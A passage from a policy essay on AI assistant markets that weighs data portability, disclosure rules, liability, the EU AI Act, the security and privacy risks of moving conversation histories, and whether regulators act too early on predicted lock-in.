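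Requiring labs to disclose their user-facing safety practices might improve their conduct even before any users leave. For example, a lab that had to display "our contractors may read this" above the first message box could decide to stop having contractors review conversations to avoid the embarrassment.

### Protecting people who are not customers

Portability and disclosure give the gardener little reason to pay for protecting other people from cyberattacks. Portability could even weaken that protection slightly by making it easier to leave a lab with a strict filter.

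Information about these dangers is still useful to people other than customers. A California law passed in 2025 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Regulators, journalists, insurers and the labs' own staff can act on that information.

The usual proposals for protecting third parties are liability and direct standards. Liability gives a lab a reason to prevent harm to third parties even when its customers don't care, and in Choi and colleagues' model, enough liability makes both labs test even when lock-in is strong. But a hospital that was attacked would have to show that a particular assistant had helped the attacker, which is difficult when the attacker used several. Liability also does little about harms larger than a lab could pay for.

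A direct standard requires specific precautions before any harm occurs. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. If every lab must have a filter against cyberattacks, a lab no longer loses customers to competitors by having a strict one, so a standard can reduce the danger that easy switching poses to third parties. Standards work less well where technical tests are unreliable, as they are for loss of control, or where people can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

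### Security and privacy risks

A tool that lets the gardener move a year of conversations in a few minutes would also let a thief with her password take them. Phone companies had this problem when criminals transferred victims' numbers to their own phones to intercept bank codes. In 2023 the US Federal Communications Commission ordered carriers to verify customers more securely before moving a number. An assistant's history is more revealing than a phone number, and a customer can't change it after a theft.

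A scammer could also set up an attractive assistant just to collect the histories users import. The Data Transfer Initiative's registry is meant to guard against this, though a long approval process would shut out honest newcomers as well. Some users already take bigger risks. The Initiative describes people giving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, access to all their files and passwords, which it calls "wildly insecure". A safe, official way to transfer data might persuade some of them to stop.

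The history also contains other people's information, such as details about the gardener's father and her clients' addresses. Article 20 forbids transfers that harm the rights of others, but nobody is likely to ask the clients before a transfer. Interoperability raises the same problem because an assistant that can read her screen can also read the messages her friends send her.

Google objects to the Android order on security grounds, arguing that outside developers don't have the same incentive to protect the phone. It also argues that ChatGPT and Claude already serve millions of Android users under the restrictions on ordinary apps. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), from the free-market think tank network EPICENTER, adds that EU cybersecurity law requires companies to limit access to what is strictly necessary, while the Digital Markets Act requires Google to widen it. Google gains commercially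 from keeping rivals out, as Amazon does with shopping agents, but the security risk may still be real. Certification is a reasonable compromise if the certifiers are independent and quick.

### Acting early in a young market

Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, compares AI regulators to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they haven't yet committed. Technology markets often look settled until a new product overturns them, as when the iPhone and Android displaced Nokia and BlackBerry. Barnett mainly defends partnerships between large platforms and AI developers, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI, and doesn't address portability. But the warning against acting on predicted harm applies to any rule based on a forecast of lock-in, and ChatGPT's falling share of users supports it.

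The case for waiting is weaker if waiting makes the problem harder to fix, as AGCM argued about WhatsApp. Nokia's fall shows only that locked-in customers eventually leave for something much better, and they may put up with worse privacy for years before they do.

Rules also differ in how much harm they do if the forecast of lock-in is wrong. If assistants turn out to create little lock-in, a duty to export conversations will have required only a modest amount of engineering from the labs. A detailed list of phone features could do more harm. It may fit the assistants of 2026 better than those of 2030, and Google gains less from inventing a function if it must share it with rivals as soon as its own services get it. A duty to hand over inferred preferences falls in between. It would let users switch without losing what is hardest to move by other means, but a lab would have less reason to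 work out what a user likes if a competitor could have the result on request.
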